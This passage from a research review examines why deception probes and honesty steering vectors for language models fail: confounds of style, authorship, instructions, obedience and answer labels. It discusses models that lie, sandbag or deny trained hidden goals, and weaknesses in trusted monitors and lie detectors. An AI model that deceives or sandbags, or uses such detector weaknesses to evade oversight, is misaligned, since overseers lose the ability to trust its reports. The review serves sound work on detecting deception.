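The last two rows average over different sets of styles, so the difference between them only approximates the gain. The difference is still very large, especially for the 27B model, where the original probe did no better than chance.

Unlike length in the earlier examples, style could not have predicted the label here, because all the original training data was neutral. A new style that raised every score by the same amount would not have affected the AUROC, which depends only on the order of the scores. If the honest and deceptive answers shared each new style, the change in style must therefore have changed the order of their scores. This suggests that the probe relied on something that separates the two classes in neutral prose but not in the new styles. A text-only baseline would not have revealed the problem, since it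 scored below 0.5 on the neutral data for the 12B model. Kumar ruled out one possible explanation, the model's uncertainty about the next token, because removing its contribution changed the AUROC by at most 0.004.

*Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* breaks activations down into principal components, the directions along which they vary most. The components with large weights in a probe appear to encode surface features of the training source, while those that transfer to other datasets appear to encode the contrast between honesty and deception more abstractly. A language model selected the components that seemed likely to transfer, based on the texts that activated each one most and least. A probe on these components closed 78 percent of the gap between an ordinary probe and a probe on ideally chosen components on a test about insider trading, but only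 25 percent on a sandbagging test.

Kumar attributes the drop from 0.759 to 0.485 to the probe's training data, not to larger models being harder to probe. Once that data included several styles, the 27B model was as easy to probe as the 4B model. More varied data would not have helped if larger models encoded deception in a form that no linear probe could read across styles. This is a good argument against a fixed limit on probing larger models, but it does not explain why the original probe did so much worse on the 27B model. Kumar also tested the remedy at only two sizes in one model family.

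Other studies have found the opposite trend. *Did you lie?* (2026) tested four lie detectors, two of them activation probes, on 31 open-weight models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. When prompts told the models to lie, all four detectors worked better on more capable models, with rank correlations between 0.41 and 0.71. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, from the research organization FAR.AI, also found that larger models gave stronger detectors, across Llama 3 models from 1B to 405B and Qwen 3 models from 0.6B to 32B.

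These trends may not hold for models that have learned to lie through training. *Did you lie?* also fine-tuned 13 models to lie, and the probes did much worse on them. When a prompt was used instead of fine-tuning to produce one of the trained behaviors, one probe kept an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.93. The fine-tuning, rather than the behavior itself, therefore seems to have caused that probe's decline.

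Kumar's probes were probably detecting the instruction to lie, and training on varied styles may have helped them detect it more reliably. Between 29 and 41 percent of the answers labeled deceptive may not have been deceptive, because the models sometimes answered correctly when told to lie. A perfect lie detector would rank those answers no higher than honest ones, so its AUROC would be only about 0.80 to 0.86. The probes scored 0.998 or more, and Kumar accepts that they cannot tell successful deception from failed attempts.

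Kumar changed only the style of the text, keeping the 27B model and its probe fixed, and the probe's AUROC fell from 1.000 to 0.485.

### Which model wrote the text

Honest and deceptive texts can also differ in who wrote them. In *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity*, Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues (2026) studied a sandbagging detector that classifies text embeddings, which are vectors that a separate model computes from finished text. Because the detector doesn't need activations from the model under suspicion, it is attractive for monitoring models whose activations outsiders cannot access. Like a probe, its classifier is trained on labeled honest and deceptive texts.

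The researchers measured recall, the share of deceptive texts that the detector catches. Recall was 89 percent (95 percent interval, 82 to 94) when the evaluation mixed texts from different models, but 2 percent (0 to 8) when the honest and deceptive texts came from the same model.

Language models differ in wording and layout, and an embedding can preserve those differences. If one model wrote most of the deceptive texts and another wrote most of the honest ones, a classifier could score well by telling the two models apart. If each model wrote all the texts in its class, deception and authorship can't be separated in that dataset.

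Lin and colleagues found a related problem in trusted monitoring, in which a model that developers trust checks the output of one they do not. Suspicion correlated with correctness at −0.66, so the monitor tended to rate wrong answers as more suspicious. This is a serious flaw in a sandbagging test, because a model that lacks the ability also gives wrong answers.

The researchers also tried cross-context consistency, an alternative described in *Same Question, Different Lies*. It caught 67 percent of deceptive cases and wrongly flagged 5 percent of honest ones. The evaluator asks the same question in several paraphrases and measures the cosine distance between the embeddings of the answers. A model that does not know the answer tends to be confused in a similar way each time, but one that is pretending has to choose how to look weak, so its answers vary more. The method needs no training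 data, and it compares a model's answers only with one another, so the texts being compared always have the same author.

These figures can't be carried over to activation probes, but researchers can easily make the same mistake with probes. They often record a model's activations while it reads transcripts that people or other models wrote. If the deceptive transcripts have a different author from the honest ones, the activations may encode the difference in writing. A similar problem arises if the honest activations come from an original model and the deceptive ones from a copy fine-tuned to deceive, since fine-tuning can change activations in ways unrelated to deception.

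Lin and colleagues exposed the confound by giving the method honest texts from two different models. The method separated the two sets with high accuracy, even though neither contained deception.

### Honest text that resembles deception

The opposite control keeps the wording of a lie but removes the intent to deceive. *Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (Gupta, Nutter and colleagues, 2026) applied it to two existing probes for Llama 3.3 70B. One was trained on pairs of instructions to complete a fact honestly or deceptively, and the other on role-play scenarios in which a character has a reason to lie.

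The researchers wrote new scenarios in which the model is visibly not trying to fool the user and labeled all the responses honest, so every response a probe flags is a false positive. They averaged the probe's scores over all the tokens in a response.

| Scenario | What the model does | Responses flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm | completes a fact with obvious irony | 87 to 100% |
| Wrong answers only | plays a game in which false answers are the rule | 87 to 100% |
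| Recital | delivers a given line as an actor in a rehearsal | 87 to 100% |
| Medieval peasant | completes a fact as a 14th-century farmer would | 96% (role-play probe), 4% (instruction probe) |
| Alien | completes a fact as a newcomer to Earth | below 36% |
| Paraphrase and translation | rewords or translates a character's deceptive line | below 36% |

The peasant scenario is the same test for both probes, which differ only in their training. The role-play probe may have learned to detect a model playing a character, or false claims made in character. It also flagged more responses than the instruction probe in the other scenarios.

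One reply is that many of these responses are false, and a developer may want an alarm for false statements whatever their cause. Gupta and colleagues designed the scenarios to produce harmless falsehoods, and in their example the peasant claims that the human eye can see evil spirits. Such statements are lies by von Klinski and colleagues' definition, even when the model makes them in character. Falsehood might also explain why the alien did better than the peasant, since the alien in the published example correctly names Russia as the largest country.

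This reply is convincing for "wrong answers only" and for the peasant, but less so for sarcasm. A response that calls the Mona Lisa an utterly unknown masterpiece and adds "yeah right" conveys that the painting is famous. Falsehood alone is also not enough to trigger these probes, since most of the paraphrases and translations did not trigger them even though they repeat a character's false claims. But those responses often include a sentence about the task, such as a note that the translation keeps the original tone, and averaging over tokens would dilute the deceptive part.

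Whether flagging a joke is a mistake also depends on the probe's purpose. An alarm during a game of wrong answers might be acceptable in a medical chatbot, but the same probe would raise frequent false alarms in a service that writes fiction. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* notes that earlier probes sometimes flagged harmless creative writing. Probes aimed at particular kinds of deception, such as concealment or exaggeration, improved accuracy by 20 percent on average across ten scenarios. The preprint of the same work, *Building Better Deception Probes Using Targeted Instruction Pairs* (2026), recommends that organizations build specialized probes for the threats they face instead of looking for a universal one. This is sensible, but developers still have to find out what a specialized probe responds to.

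The percentages apply to two probes on one model, and Gupta and colleagues warn that other probes may behave differently. The instruction probe was also at a disadvantage because it was trained on unfinished statements but tested on whole responses. But Apollo Research, the AI safety organization that trained the probes, had seen similar problems. It describes failures with no easy explanation, including a case in which a probe fired on an objectively honest response.

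The recital results are the hardest to explain if the probes detect deception. Gupta and colleagues gave the model lines to rehearse that the original role-play data counted as deceptive, such as a student's excuse that a grandmother had needed urgent surgery. The wording was unchanged and nobody was being misled, yet both probes flagged at least 87 percent of the lines.

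## Probes that read the instruction instead of the lie

Honest and deceptive examples can match in length, layout, author and wording and still differ in the prompt. One influential design for deception probes depends on this difference. In *Representation Engineering*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) placed each true statement once after an instruction to be honest and once after an instruction to be dishonest. The statement stays the same, so the instruction alone determines the label. A probe trained this way, an instruction-pair probe, distinguished the two instructions on held-out examples with over 90 percent accuracy.

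In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) used the design to build the detector that Apollo Research tested. Their prompt told the model to pretend to be an honest or a dishonest person making statements about the world. They then inserted a true statement as the model's response and trained a logistic regression to predict, from the activations on the response, which instruction came before it. They left out the last five tokens, so most of the activations came from before the statement was complete.

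The probe trained on this simple dataset reached AUROCs above 0.96 on tests that included sandbagging and a scenario in which the model conceals insider trading without being told to lie. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also reported that it caught at least 96 percent of deceptive responses while flagging 1 percent of honest ones. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving replicated the work and found an error in the code that set the threshold. After they corrected it, the probe caught 73.2 percent. The correction doesn't change the AUROCs, because they don't depend on a threshold.

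The instruction is meant to give the model an intention to deceive while the words stay fixed, so that the probe has to detect the intention. But in the training data, the instruction to deceive and the intention to deceive always occur together, so the probe could detect either one. None of the responses is a lie, and Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues acknowledge that the inserted statements "contain no actual deception".

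### How far the instruction and the lie agree

When the model writes its own answers, we can measure how often the two labels agree. Suppose half of the prompts ask for honesty and half for deception. Let d₁ be the share of lies under the honest instruction and d₂ the share under the deceptive one. The labels "deceptive instruction" and "lie" then agree on this fraction of the examples:

½ × [(1 − d₁) + d₂]

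In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu measured shares of 0.118 and 0.688 for Llama 3.1 8B, which gives an agreement of 0.785 between the instruction label and the lie label. If a model always obeys, the agreement is 1, and no example can show which of the two labels the probe has learned.

Because the model sometimes told the truth when instructed to lie, a researcher can keep the deceptive instruction fixed and check whether the probe ranks the lies above the truthful answers. Jayabahu tried this with five wordings of the instructions, holding out one at a time, but only two produced at least 25 answers of each type. On those two, the AUROCs were 0.607 and 0.080. These probes read the last token of the prompt, before the answer exists, so at best they could have predicted a lie. Even so, a probe that had detected an intention to lie should not rank truthful answers above lies almost every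 time, as the one with an AUROC of 0.080 did.

Probes can also fire on honest text that relates to deception. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues write that their probe partly depends on whether the scenario is related to deception. Zou and colleagues saw the same in a scenario where a student with a bad grade has secretly thrown out the teacher's gradebook, and the teacher then asks the students to report their own grades. In one answer, the student reports the grade truthfully but mentions the temptation to "say that I did better", and the detector fired on that phrase.

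Levy (2024), in *Is this lie detector really just a lie detector?*, built a detector of this type for Mistral 7B and tested it on ordinary requests. It fired on fiction, but also on correct code and arithmetic. It reacted little to a question about spending 3 of 10 dollars, but fired on the same question about 10 "qubiots". Levy suggests that the detector responds whenever the model does something other than recall facts. Training it to treat fiction as honest stopped the false alarms on fiction, but not those on reasoning.

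In one of Levy's examples, the model was asked to fabricate something about Shakespeare's works but instead wrote a true sentence about his influence, and the detector rated the response honest. In another, the score changed from dishonest to honest when the model stopped describing a misconception and began to correct it. A probe that registered only the instruction would not have changed its score partway through. These are single examples, but they suggest that what such a probe learns from the instruction also responds to the content of the answer.

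### Labels that coincide in training

An earlier type of probe failed because two labels coincided, without any instructions being involved. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's truth probe, a small neural network trained on true and false statements about subjects such as cities, animals and companies. On LLaMA 30B, the rebuilt probes correctly classified 81 to 83 percent of scientific statements, depending on the layer, from a collection that was not in their training data. When Levinstein and Herrmann negated the statements, changing "The earth orbits the sun" to "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", accuracy fell to between 37 and 41 percent, worse than guessing.

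Let t be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let p be +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The product t·p is +1 if the claim would be true without the "not" and −1 otherwise. Nearly all the training statements were affirmative, so t and t·p were nearly the same label in training, although they have opposite signs on negated statements. A probe that ignored the "not" would have been right about 18 percent of the time, so these probes had probably learned a mixture of t and t·p.

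Levinstein and Herrmann retrained the probes with the affirmative scientific statements and 550 negated statements about companies. Accuracy on the negated scientific statements rose only to 53–60 percent, which they took as further evidence that the probes had not found a representation of truth. But the negations were only about 3 percent of the new training set, so t and t·p still agreed on almost all of it. Bürger and colleagues (2024), whose work Jayabahu summarizes, found that a direction learned from affirmative statements mixes truth with a component that depends on negation, and that training on both types of statement separates the two.

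Jayabahu uses "perfect aliasing" to describe two candidate labels that always agree, and studies it in a game. The prompt sets an "access flag" to 0 or 1, and a user who claims to be an ally or a rival asks for its value. The model earns a reward for telling allies the truth and rivals the opposite. A probe trained only on conversations with allies learns to predict the flag. In those conversations the flag always equals the rewarded answer, so training on the rewarded answer would produce the same weights.

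With rivals, the rewarded answer is always the opposite of the flag, so if the probe's AUROC for the flag is A, its AUROC for the rewarded answer is 1 − A. This relationship follows from the labels, but A has to be measured. Gemma 2 9B learned through reward to lie to rivals every time. At its final layer, A averaged 0.006 over three training runs, although a probe trained on both allies and rivals scored 1.000.

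A linear probe could still read the flag, so the 0.006 doesn't show that the model had learned to hide the truth or had stopped representing it. The ally-trained probe was following the rewarded answer or something close to it. The same training doesn't always have this result. Two other models gave every rival the same answer whatever the flag, and their ally-trained probes scored 0.815 and 0.969.

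Validation scores would not have revealed the problem. For one wording of the instructions to Llama 3.1 8B, Jayabahu compared a probe trained on that wording with one trained on another. Both classified every held-out conversation with an ally correctly, but with rivals the first scored 0.080 and the second 0.986.

The comparison is imperfect because the mixed training set was about twice as large as the ally-only set. The prompt also states the flag in the main experiments, so the successful probe may be reading the flag copied from the prompt. The remedy also requires labeled examples of the model lying, which developers may not have if nobody has yet caught the model lying.

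### Different kinds of deception, or a confound?

The 2,000 deception probes in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* were all instruction-pair probes on Gemma 2 9B. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues varied the instructions, the factual statements, the tokens and the layer. The instructions accounted for 70.6 percent of the variance in performance, the layer for 2.7 percent, the statements for 2.5 percent and the tokens for 0.6 percent. On Llama 3.3 70B, the instructions accounted for 71.0 percent.

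Natarajan and colleagues attribute this to differences between kinds of deception. In their view, the instruction creates a particular deceptive intent, and a probe trained on one intent may miss another. They wrote instruction pairs for 16 kinds of deception, including white lies, concealment and forgery, and tested them on ten datasets. One dataset covers facts about the world that the model knows and comes from MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to lie. The standard pair scored 0.374 on this dataset, and a pair about giving convenient answers under pressure scored 0.697.

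Across the ten datasets, the standard pair averaged 0.689 and the best single replacement 0.721. Choosing the best pair for each dataset gave 0.797, but this is too optimistic because the researchers chose the pairs after seeing the results. Better evidence comes from new datasets that they wrote for each kind. The matching probe ranked in the top three for 8 of the 16 kinds, compared with about 3 expected by chance. The probe that scored best on half of a dataset also scored best on the other half 45 percent of the time, compared with 6 percent by chance.

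The kinds of deception are not very distinct, however. Probe scores for evasion, exaggeration, false alarms, forgery, tricks and white lies correlate at 0.84 to 0.97. We would also expect the 70.6 percent if the probes were reading the instruction, because changing the instruction would then change what they read.

A probe for the wrong kind of deception should score near 0.5, so that alone doesn't easily explain the score of 0.374. With about 200 responses in the dataset, 0.374 is roughly three standard errors below 0.5 by the usual approximation, so something probably pushed the ranking in the wrong direction. A possible cause appears in one of the paper's examples, where the prompt makes the model a Boeing spokesperson and tells it to protect the company's reputation. An executive asks whether Boeing knew about software problems before the 737 MAX crashes. When the model answers truthfully,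 the standard probe flags the answer as deceptive. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the probe may treat the truth as deceptive when the role calls for a lie.

The training data used by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues could teach a probe to detect disobedience instead of deception. Every statement they inserted was true, so it obeyed the honest instruction and disobeyed the dishonest one. The examples labeled deceptive were therefore also the ones that disobeyed the instruction. Leaving out the last five tokens of each statement weakens this cue, but the model may already expect the statement to be true before it reaches them.

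An experiment could separate these explanations. The researcher takes honest and deceptive answers of one kind and puts each answer after two prompts, one that calls for a lie and one that calls for the truth. A probe that has only learned another kind of deception should do equally badly with both prompts. A probe that responds to whether the answer obeys the prompt should score below 0.5 after the call for a lie and above 0.5 after the call for the truth. A probe that responds only to the instruction would stay near 0.5 with both, since the honest and deceptive answers follow the same prompt. To distinguish this last probe from one that learned the wrong kind of deception, the researcher could retrain it with true and false answers after each instruction and see whether it improves on the other kinds.

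Comparing lies told with and without an instruction gives weaker evidence, because the two may differ in subtlety as well as in the prompt. In *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, Luikham (2026) found that the directions for spontaneous and instructed deception in Llama 3.1 70B had a cosine similarity of about 0.5, compared with 0.011 by chance, so the two have something in common. A probe trained on spontaneous deception scored 0.999 on instructed deception, while the best probe trained on instructed deception scored 0.918 on spontaneous deception. This gap is consistent with a confound, since only the instructed data let a probe succeed by detecting the instruction. Luikham suggests instead that spontaneous deception leaves subtler traces, or that its noisier labels made the probe less dependent on details of the setting.

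The gap was larger in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, where detectors scored 0.90 to 1.00 on instructed deception but 0.53 to 0.72 on spontaneous deception. Fewer than one in ten deceptive responses were spontaneous, so the overall scores were still 0.94 and 0.98.

### Lies told in character

Von Klinski and colleagues ran a version of the experiment with lies told in character. They wrote 15 personas who reject established facts. Five come from the real world (such as a flat-earther), five from fiction (a wizard from Harry Potter) and five from history (a medieval physician). For each persona, Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B each answered about 100 yes-or-no questions in a short sentence, once as the persona and once as a helpful assistant. After review, the dataset contained 8,916 responses.

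In this form, the system prompt reveals the label, because every false answer follows a persona prompt and every true one follows the assistant prompt. The researchers therefore made a second version, the shared-persona prefill, which puts both answers after the persona prompt. The model reads "You are a staunch conspiracy theorist" before both the claim that the government faked the Moon landing and the statement that the landing was real. In a third version, both answers follow the assistant prompt. The table gives AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B. A high score means the probe ranks true answers as more honest than false ones.

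| Training data of the probe | Each answer after its own prompt | Both after the persona prompt | Both after the assistant prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction pairs (Goldowsky-Dill) | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.819 |
| Instruction pairs (Zou) | 0.921 | 0.824 | 0.602 |
| Role-play with a motive to lie (Goldowsky-Dill) | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.893 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" (Cooney) | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.991 |
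| Paired honest and dishonest chats (DolusChat) | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.986 |
| True and false statements in chat form | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.976 |

Goldowsky-Dill's instruction-pair probe falls from 0.862 to 0.438 when both answers follow the persona prompt, but scores 0.819 when both follow the assistant prompt. The answers are the same in all three columns, so different kinds of deception can't explain the fall. Inserting text that the model would not have written can't explain it alone either, because the assistant version does that too. The probe trained on replies to "Did you lie?" changes even more, from 0.328 to 0.991.

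Zou's probe does better after the persona prompt than after the assistant prompt, the opposite of what the obedience explanation predicts. It used nearly the same training data as Goldowsky-Dill's probe, but a different layer and a different method of finding the direction. On Gemma 3, it fell from 0.982 when each answer followed its own prompt to 0.201 when the answers followed the persona prompt. So the training data alone do not determine how confounded a probe is.

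### Truth against likelihood, belief and obedience

The persona prompt changes several things together. It makes the false answer more likely, makes it agree with the character's beliefs and makes it the obedient answer. Von Klinski and colleagues built a separate test for each, in which the true answer is always on the wrong side of the suspected confound:

- **Likelihood.** A scoring rule rewards wrong answers over many rounds, until the model expects another wrong answer.
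- **Persona belief.** The model plays Nora, who privately believes that 7 × 6 is 13, and the prompt allows the reply to agree or disagree with her.
- **Compliance.** The true answer breaks a formatting instruction and the false one follows it.

| Training data of the probe | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction pairs (Goldowsky-Dill) | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
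| Instruction pairs (Zou) | 0.588 | 1.000 | 0.069 |
| Role-play with a motive to lie (Goldowsky-Dill) | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" (Cooney) | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| Paired honest and dishonest chats (DolusChat) | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| True and false statements in chat form | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |

All six probes score below 0.4 on compliance. A preference for one type of bracket is unlikely to explain this, because some test items require square brackets and others round ones. The probes trained on chats and on plain statements do just as badly as those trained on instruction pairs. Von Klinski and colleagues suggest that a probe may detect violations of what the model should do, rather than dishonesty. The two normally occur together because training teaches chat models to be honest.

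The tests do not explain every failure. The DolusChat probe has the lowest compliance score in the table, but its performance barely drops after the persona prompt, where answering truthfully also means disobeying. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe scored at least 0.990 on all three tests but only 0.171 on the shared-persona prefill. Breaking a rule about brackets may differ from stepping out of character. The authors conclude that other confounds probably remain.

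### The repaired training set

The three tests also showed what the training data lacked. Von Klinski and colleagues trained a new logistic probe on simple facts about cities, Spanish words and chemical symbols, split equally among three formats. In the first, the user asks for a fact and the response is a true or false affirmative statement. The second uses negated statements, which address the failure Levinstein and Herrmann found.

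In the third format, the honest reply disobeys the system prompt. For example, the system prompt might instruct the model to answer "No" to every question, and the user asks whether oxygen has the symbol O. The training data include both replies, with "Yes" labeled honest and "No" labeled deceptive. When the true answer is "No", the instruction is to answer "Yes", so neither word is always the honest one. The model gives the false reply a probability of more than 99 percent, so the honest reply is also the unlikely one.

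On Llama, the new probe scored 0.976 on the shared-persona prefill and 1.000 on each of the three tests. A probe on the same kind of statements but without the third format scored 0.885 on the prefill and 0.105 on compliance. A version without the facts about chemical symbols did as well as the new probe, so those facts were not responsible for the gain.

The authors warn that the perfect scores "should not come as a big surprise", since they designed the training data to remove these three confounds. The scores confirm that the design worked, but they don't show that the probe would resist a confound nobody had anticipated. The 0.976 on the persona test is more informative because the training data contain no personas. But that test has the same structure as the third format. In both, the false answer is obedient and likely.

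With that structure, the new probe could simply be treating disobedience as honest. The version with both answers after the assistant prompt rules this out, because the true answer there is the obedient one and the probe scored 0.978. Its score barely depends on which answer the prompt favors. This is good evidence that obedience was a large part of the problem in role-play, and that a modest change to the training data can fix it. It is weaker evidence about concealment or exaggeration, which the personas do not test.

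The probe's lowest scores were for fictional characters, including 0.693 for the wizard on Gemma 3 with the persona prompt. The DolusChat probe, trained on far more data, did slightly better on that model overall (0.934 compared with 0.900). Von Klinski and colleagues tested only single questions, on models of up to 70 billion parameters, and set every persona with a system prompt. Their results may not hold for a model that drifts into a role over a long conversation. Because the label is factual truth, the training data would not teach the probe to catch the misleading true statements that Berger studied.

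### Is a falsehood told in character a lie?

The persona results depend on counting falsehoods told in character as lies. Von Klinski and colleagues count them because a user who reads that the Moon landing was a hoax receives the same false information whether the model meant to deceive or was playing a part.

The opposite decision is also defensible. Cooney and colleagues accept that a role-play prompt may lead a model to adopt the false belief sincerely. The model would then not be lying when it states that belief, but it would be lying if it gave the true answer, just as a convinced flat-earther would be if he said that the Earth is round. A probe that flags the true answer as a lie would be right about the character but wrong about the assistant, and the shared-persona prefill would count this as a failure.

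The test with Nora is a partial check of whether the "Did you lie?" probe follows the character's beliefs. If it did, it should have preferred 13 to 42. Instead it nearly always preferred the truth, scoring 0.993, but its score fell to 0.328 on the shared-persona prefill. The character's beliefs are therefore a poor explanation for that failure, unless telling the model what Nora privately thinks affects it less than instructing it to be someone.

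The choice of label also determines which probe looks best. Gupta and colleagues label harmless falsehoods told in character as honest, but von Klinski labels them as lies, so no probe can match both sets of labels on such responses. A probe that perfectly separated truth from falsehood would do well on von Klinski's test but raise false alarms on Gupta's.

### The same denial as a lie and as the truth

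Researchers can rule out the prompt as an explanation by using the same conversation for both classes and changing only the model. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) had two models deny having the same hidden goal. Only one had been trained to have that goal, so its denial was a lie and the other's was true. With the models' reasoning removed, a probe separated the two sets of activations with an AUROC of 0.995. It flagged 94 percent of the lies and 3 percent of the honest denials.

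This probe is a small transformer that combines several layers and tokens, so the result doesn't show that a linear probe could do the same. The researchers trained it on 163,016 transcripts, most of which included a follow-up question about an earlier answer. They balanced the labels and controlled for length and number of messages. They also paired both honest and deceptive earlier answers with both honest and deceptive replies to the follow-up, so an earlier lie did not determine the label.

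The text is the same for both models, so neither the instruction nor any surface feature can explain the separation. But the models were trained differently, which could have changed their activations in ways unrelated to lying. A second test avoids this problem by using a single model and comparing transcripts about its real hidden goal with transcripts about goals it does not have. The best AUROC in that test was 0.997.

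## Surface features in steering directions

A steering direction for honesty can be the same difference in means used as a probe, with the sign reversed, and it then contains the same confound. The researcher multiplies the direction by a number α, which sets the strength, and adds the result to the activations while the model generates text.

A length confound affects steering differently from probing. In the constructed example, the difference between lies and honest answers was (3.2, 2), where the first coordinate encodes length and the second deception. A typical long lie is at (2, 1), and subtracting the vector moves it to (−1.2, −1). The second coordinate now matches an honest answer, and the first has moved 80 percent of the way from long to short. A probe with these weights works as long as most lies are long, but steering shifts the length coordinate of every answer, whatever the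 correlation between length and deception in the new data. If that coordinate affects when the model stops generating, the answers get shorter, and a judge who finds short answers more candid will report a gain in honesty. If later layers don't use the coordinate, the confound doesn't affect behavior, though it would still make the probe unreliable.

### A vector that reduces agreement

Sycophancy is close to dishonesty, since a sycophantic model endorses claims that it would otherwise reject. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (Buchan, 2026) builds a steering vector to reduce sycophancy in Llama 3 8B by subtracting the average activation before agreement from the average before disagreement. This subtraction also captures the difference between "no" and "yes". To find out whether the vector acts on sycophancy or on this difference, the paper tests both sides of 25 topics. For example,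 one user thinks the Earth is flat and another thinks it is round.

On seven topics, such as cats versus dogs, the model usually agreed with both sides, which Buchan counts as sycophancy. Steering cut agreement on these topics by 89 percent. It also cut agreement with established facts, such as that the Earth is round, by 14 percent, or 20 percent in another of Buchan's analyses. A test with only false claims would not have shown this drop, because the model rarely agreed with them even before steering. The answers did not get systematically shorter, so length is unlikely to explain the lower agreement.

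Buchan rejects a uniform push toward "no" as the explanation because the two kinds of agreement started at similar rates (93 and 96 percent) but fell by very different amounts. At rates this high, however, a large difference in the log-odds of "yes" barely changes the percentage. If the log-odds are 3 for cats and 8 for the round Earth, agreement is 95 and 99.97 percent. Lowering both log-odds by 5 reduces agreement to 12 and 95 percent. A uniform push could therefore produce much the same pattern. Buchan also accepts that the measure that best predicted the effect may reflect shallow agreement instead of sycophancy.

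### The label-outcome confound

*Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (Yuan and Vlachos, 2026) describes a more extreme case of the confound in a logical inference task. The model reads a premise and a hypothesis and answers "entailment" if the hypothesis follows, or "contradiction" if it conflicts with the premise. For example, "Alice is a friend of Bob" entails "Bob is a friend of Alice", while "Alice is married to Bob" contradicts "Alice is married to Alice". Llama 3.2 1B answered "entailment" almost every time, so it was right on 99.7 percent of the entailments and wrong on all 4,957 contradictions.

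To fix this, the researchers subtracted the average activation on failed contradiction items from the average on successful ones. They intended to contrast good reasoning with bad, but every success on these items ends in the word "contradiction" and every failure in "entailment", so the vector also points from "entailment" to "contradiction". Yuan and Vlachos call this the label-outcome confound. Because the outcome y and the answer label c are always equal here, the earlier formula for the difference in means gives 2a + 2b, and no calculation on the same examples can separate a from b.

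The same thing happens whenever a model's failures share one answer label. Suppose a model lies mainly by denying things. Asked whether it deleted a file, it answers "No" when it lies and "Yes" when it is honest. A vector from the lies to the honest answers then points partly toward "Yes". Adding it may make the model confess, even to things it never did.

### Cross-rule transfer

At first the vector looked like a complete success. When the researchers added it only to contradiction items, accuracy on them rose to 100 percent. Because they left all other items alone, there could be no side effects. They then devised a test called cross-rule transfer:

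1. Find related rules that use the same answer labels and on which the unsteered model is at least 95 percent accurate.
2. Add the vector to every item for those rules.
3. Measure the loss of accuracy, and count how many errors use the label that the vector was supposed to restore.

Better reasoning should leave correct answers on entailment items unchanged, while a preference for "contradiction" should turn them into false contradictions. On 500 entailment items, accuracy fell from 99.6 to 40.4 percent. False contradictions rose from 2 to 298 and accounted for all the errors.

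Two further results support the label explanation. Adding the vector only at the final answer token produced the whole improvement, while adding it only during the model's written reasoning produced none. On three other reasoning tasks, adding a constant to the target label's score instead of using the vector gave the same accuracy. On one of these tasks, CLUTRR, steering switched the model from always answering "entailment" to always answering "contradiction", but accuracy stayed at 50 percent, so accuracy alone would not have shown the change.

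Yuan and Vlachos write that no steering strength restores contradictions without damaging entailments, but in their sweep, accuracy on the original data is 100 percent at strengths from 0.25 to 1.0 and 68.3 percent at 1.5, the strength they chose. If those figures are right, a weaker vector might have passed the test, and the collapse is partly due to steering too strongly. Yuan and Vlachos also infer that the vector is aligned with the label direction without measuring the angle between the two.

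The numbers don't measure honesty, and the main result comes from one small model, but the way the confound arises and the test for it also apply to honesty vectors. A researcher who built an honesty vector from false denials could run the matching test by asking questions whose true answer is "no" and which the model already answers correctly. Buchan's true statements serve the same purpose for sycophancy.

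### Why behavior does not identify a direction

Suppose a vector passes such tests and reliably makes a model more truthful. It is tempting to conclude that the vector is the model's representation of honesty. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue against this inference as follows:

1. For small strengths, steering with v changes the output scores by approximately αJv. J is the Jacobian, a matrix that gives the change in each output score per unit of change in each activation coordinate.
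2. Later layers ignore some directions. If v₀ is one of them, Jv₀ = 0.
3. It follows that J(v + v₀) = Jv, so v and v + v₀ have the same effect.
4. The same holds for every multiple of v₀, so infinitely many vectors with different directions have the same effect.
5. Behavior therefore cannot show which of these vectors represents honesty.

In the constructed example, the directions (3.2, 2) and (0, 2) have the same steering effect if later layers ignore the length coordinate. But when they are used as probes and most lies are short, their AUROCs are 0.19 and 0.92, respectively.

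The second premise needs the most support. The paper's definition of equivalence requires the same output on every prompt, but J changes from prompt to prompt, so a direction that has no effect on one prompt may have an effect on another. Venkatesh and Kurapath estimate which directions the model ignores by checking where activations vary. In Llama 3.1 8B, they found variation in only about 60 of 4,096 dimensions. But they used 200 prompts, which could not have revealed more than 200 dimensions, and a direction in which activations rarely vary can still have a large effect when a researcher steers along it. They acknowledge that they did not verify the link between low variation and lack of effect.

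Their experiments show that different steering vectors can have similar effects, but not that the vectors are equivalent. They added random perpendicular directions to vectors for five traits, including truthfulness, and scored the resulting text with automatic classifiers. The classifier scores changed by about 0.12 to 0.13 standard deviations on average. The model's scores for the next token changed much more. On Qwen 2.5 3B, the truthfulness vector moved these next-token scores by a distance of 113, and the perpendicular direction moved them by another 118. In a separate test on familiar prompts, the difference in judged truthfulness reached about 0.7 standard deviations, which they attribute to a noisy classifier.

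They concede that steering works and describe the limitation as "representational, not functional". Their proof covers only the linear approximation, and they leave open whether extra constraints, such as sparsity, could single out one direction. But even without exact equivalence, a researcher can be misled if quite different vectors produce the behavior of interest.

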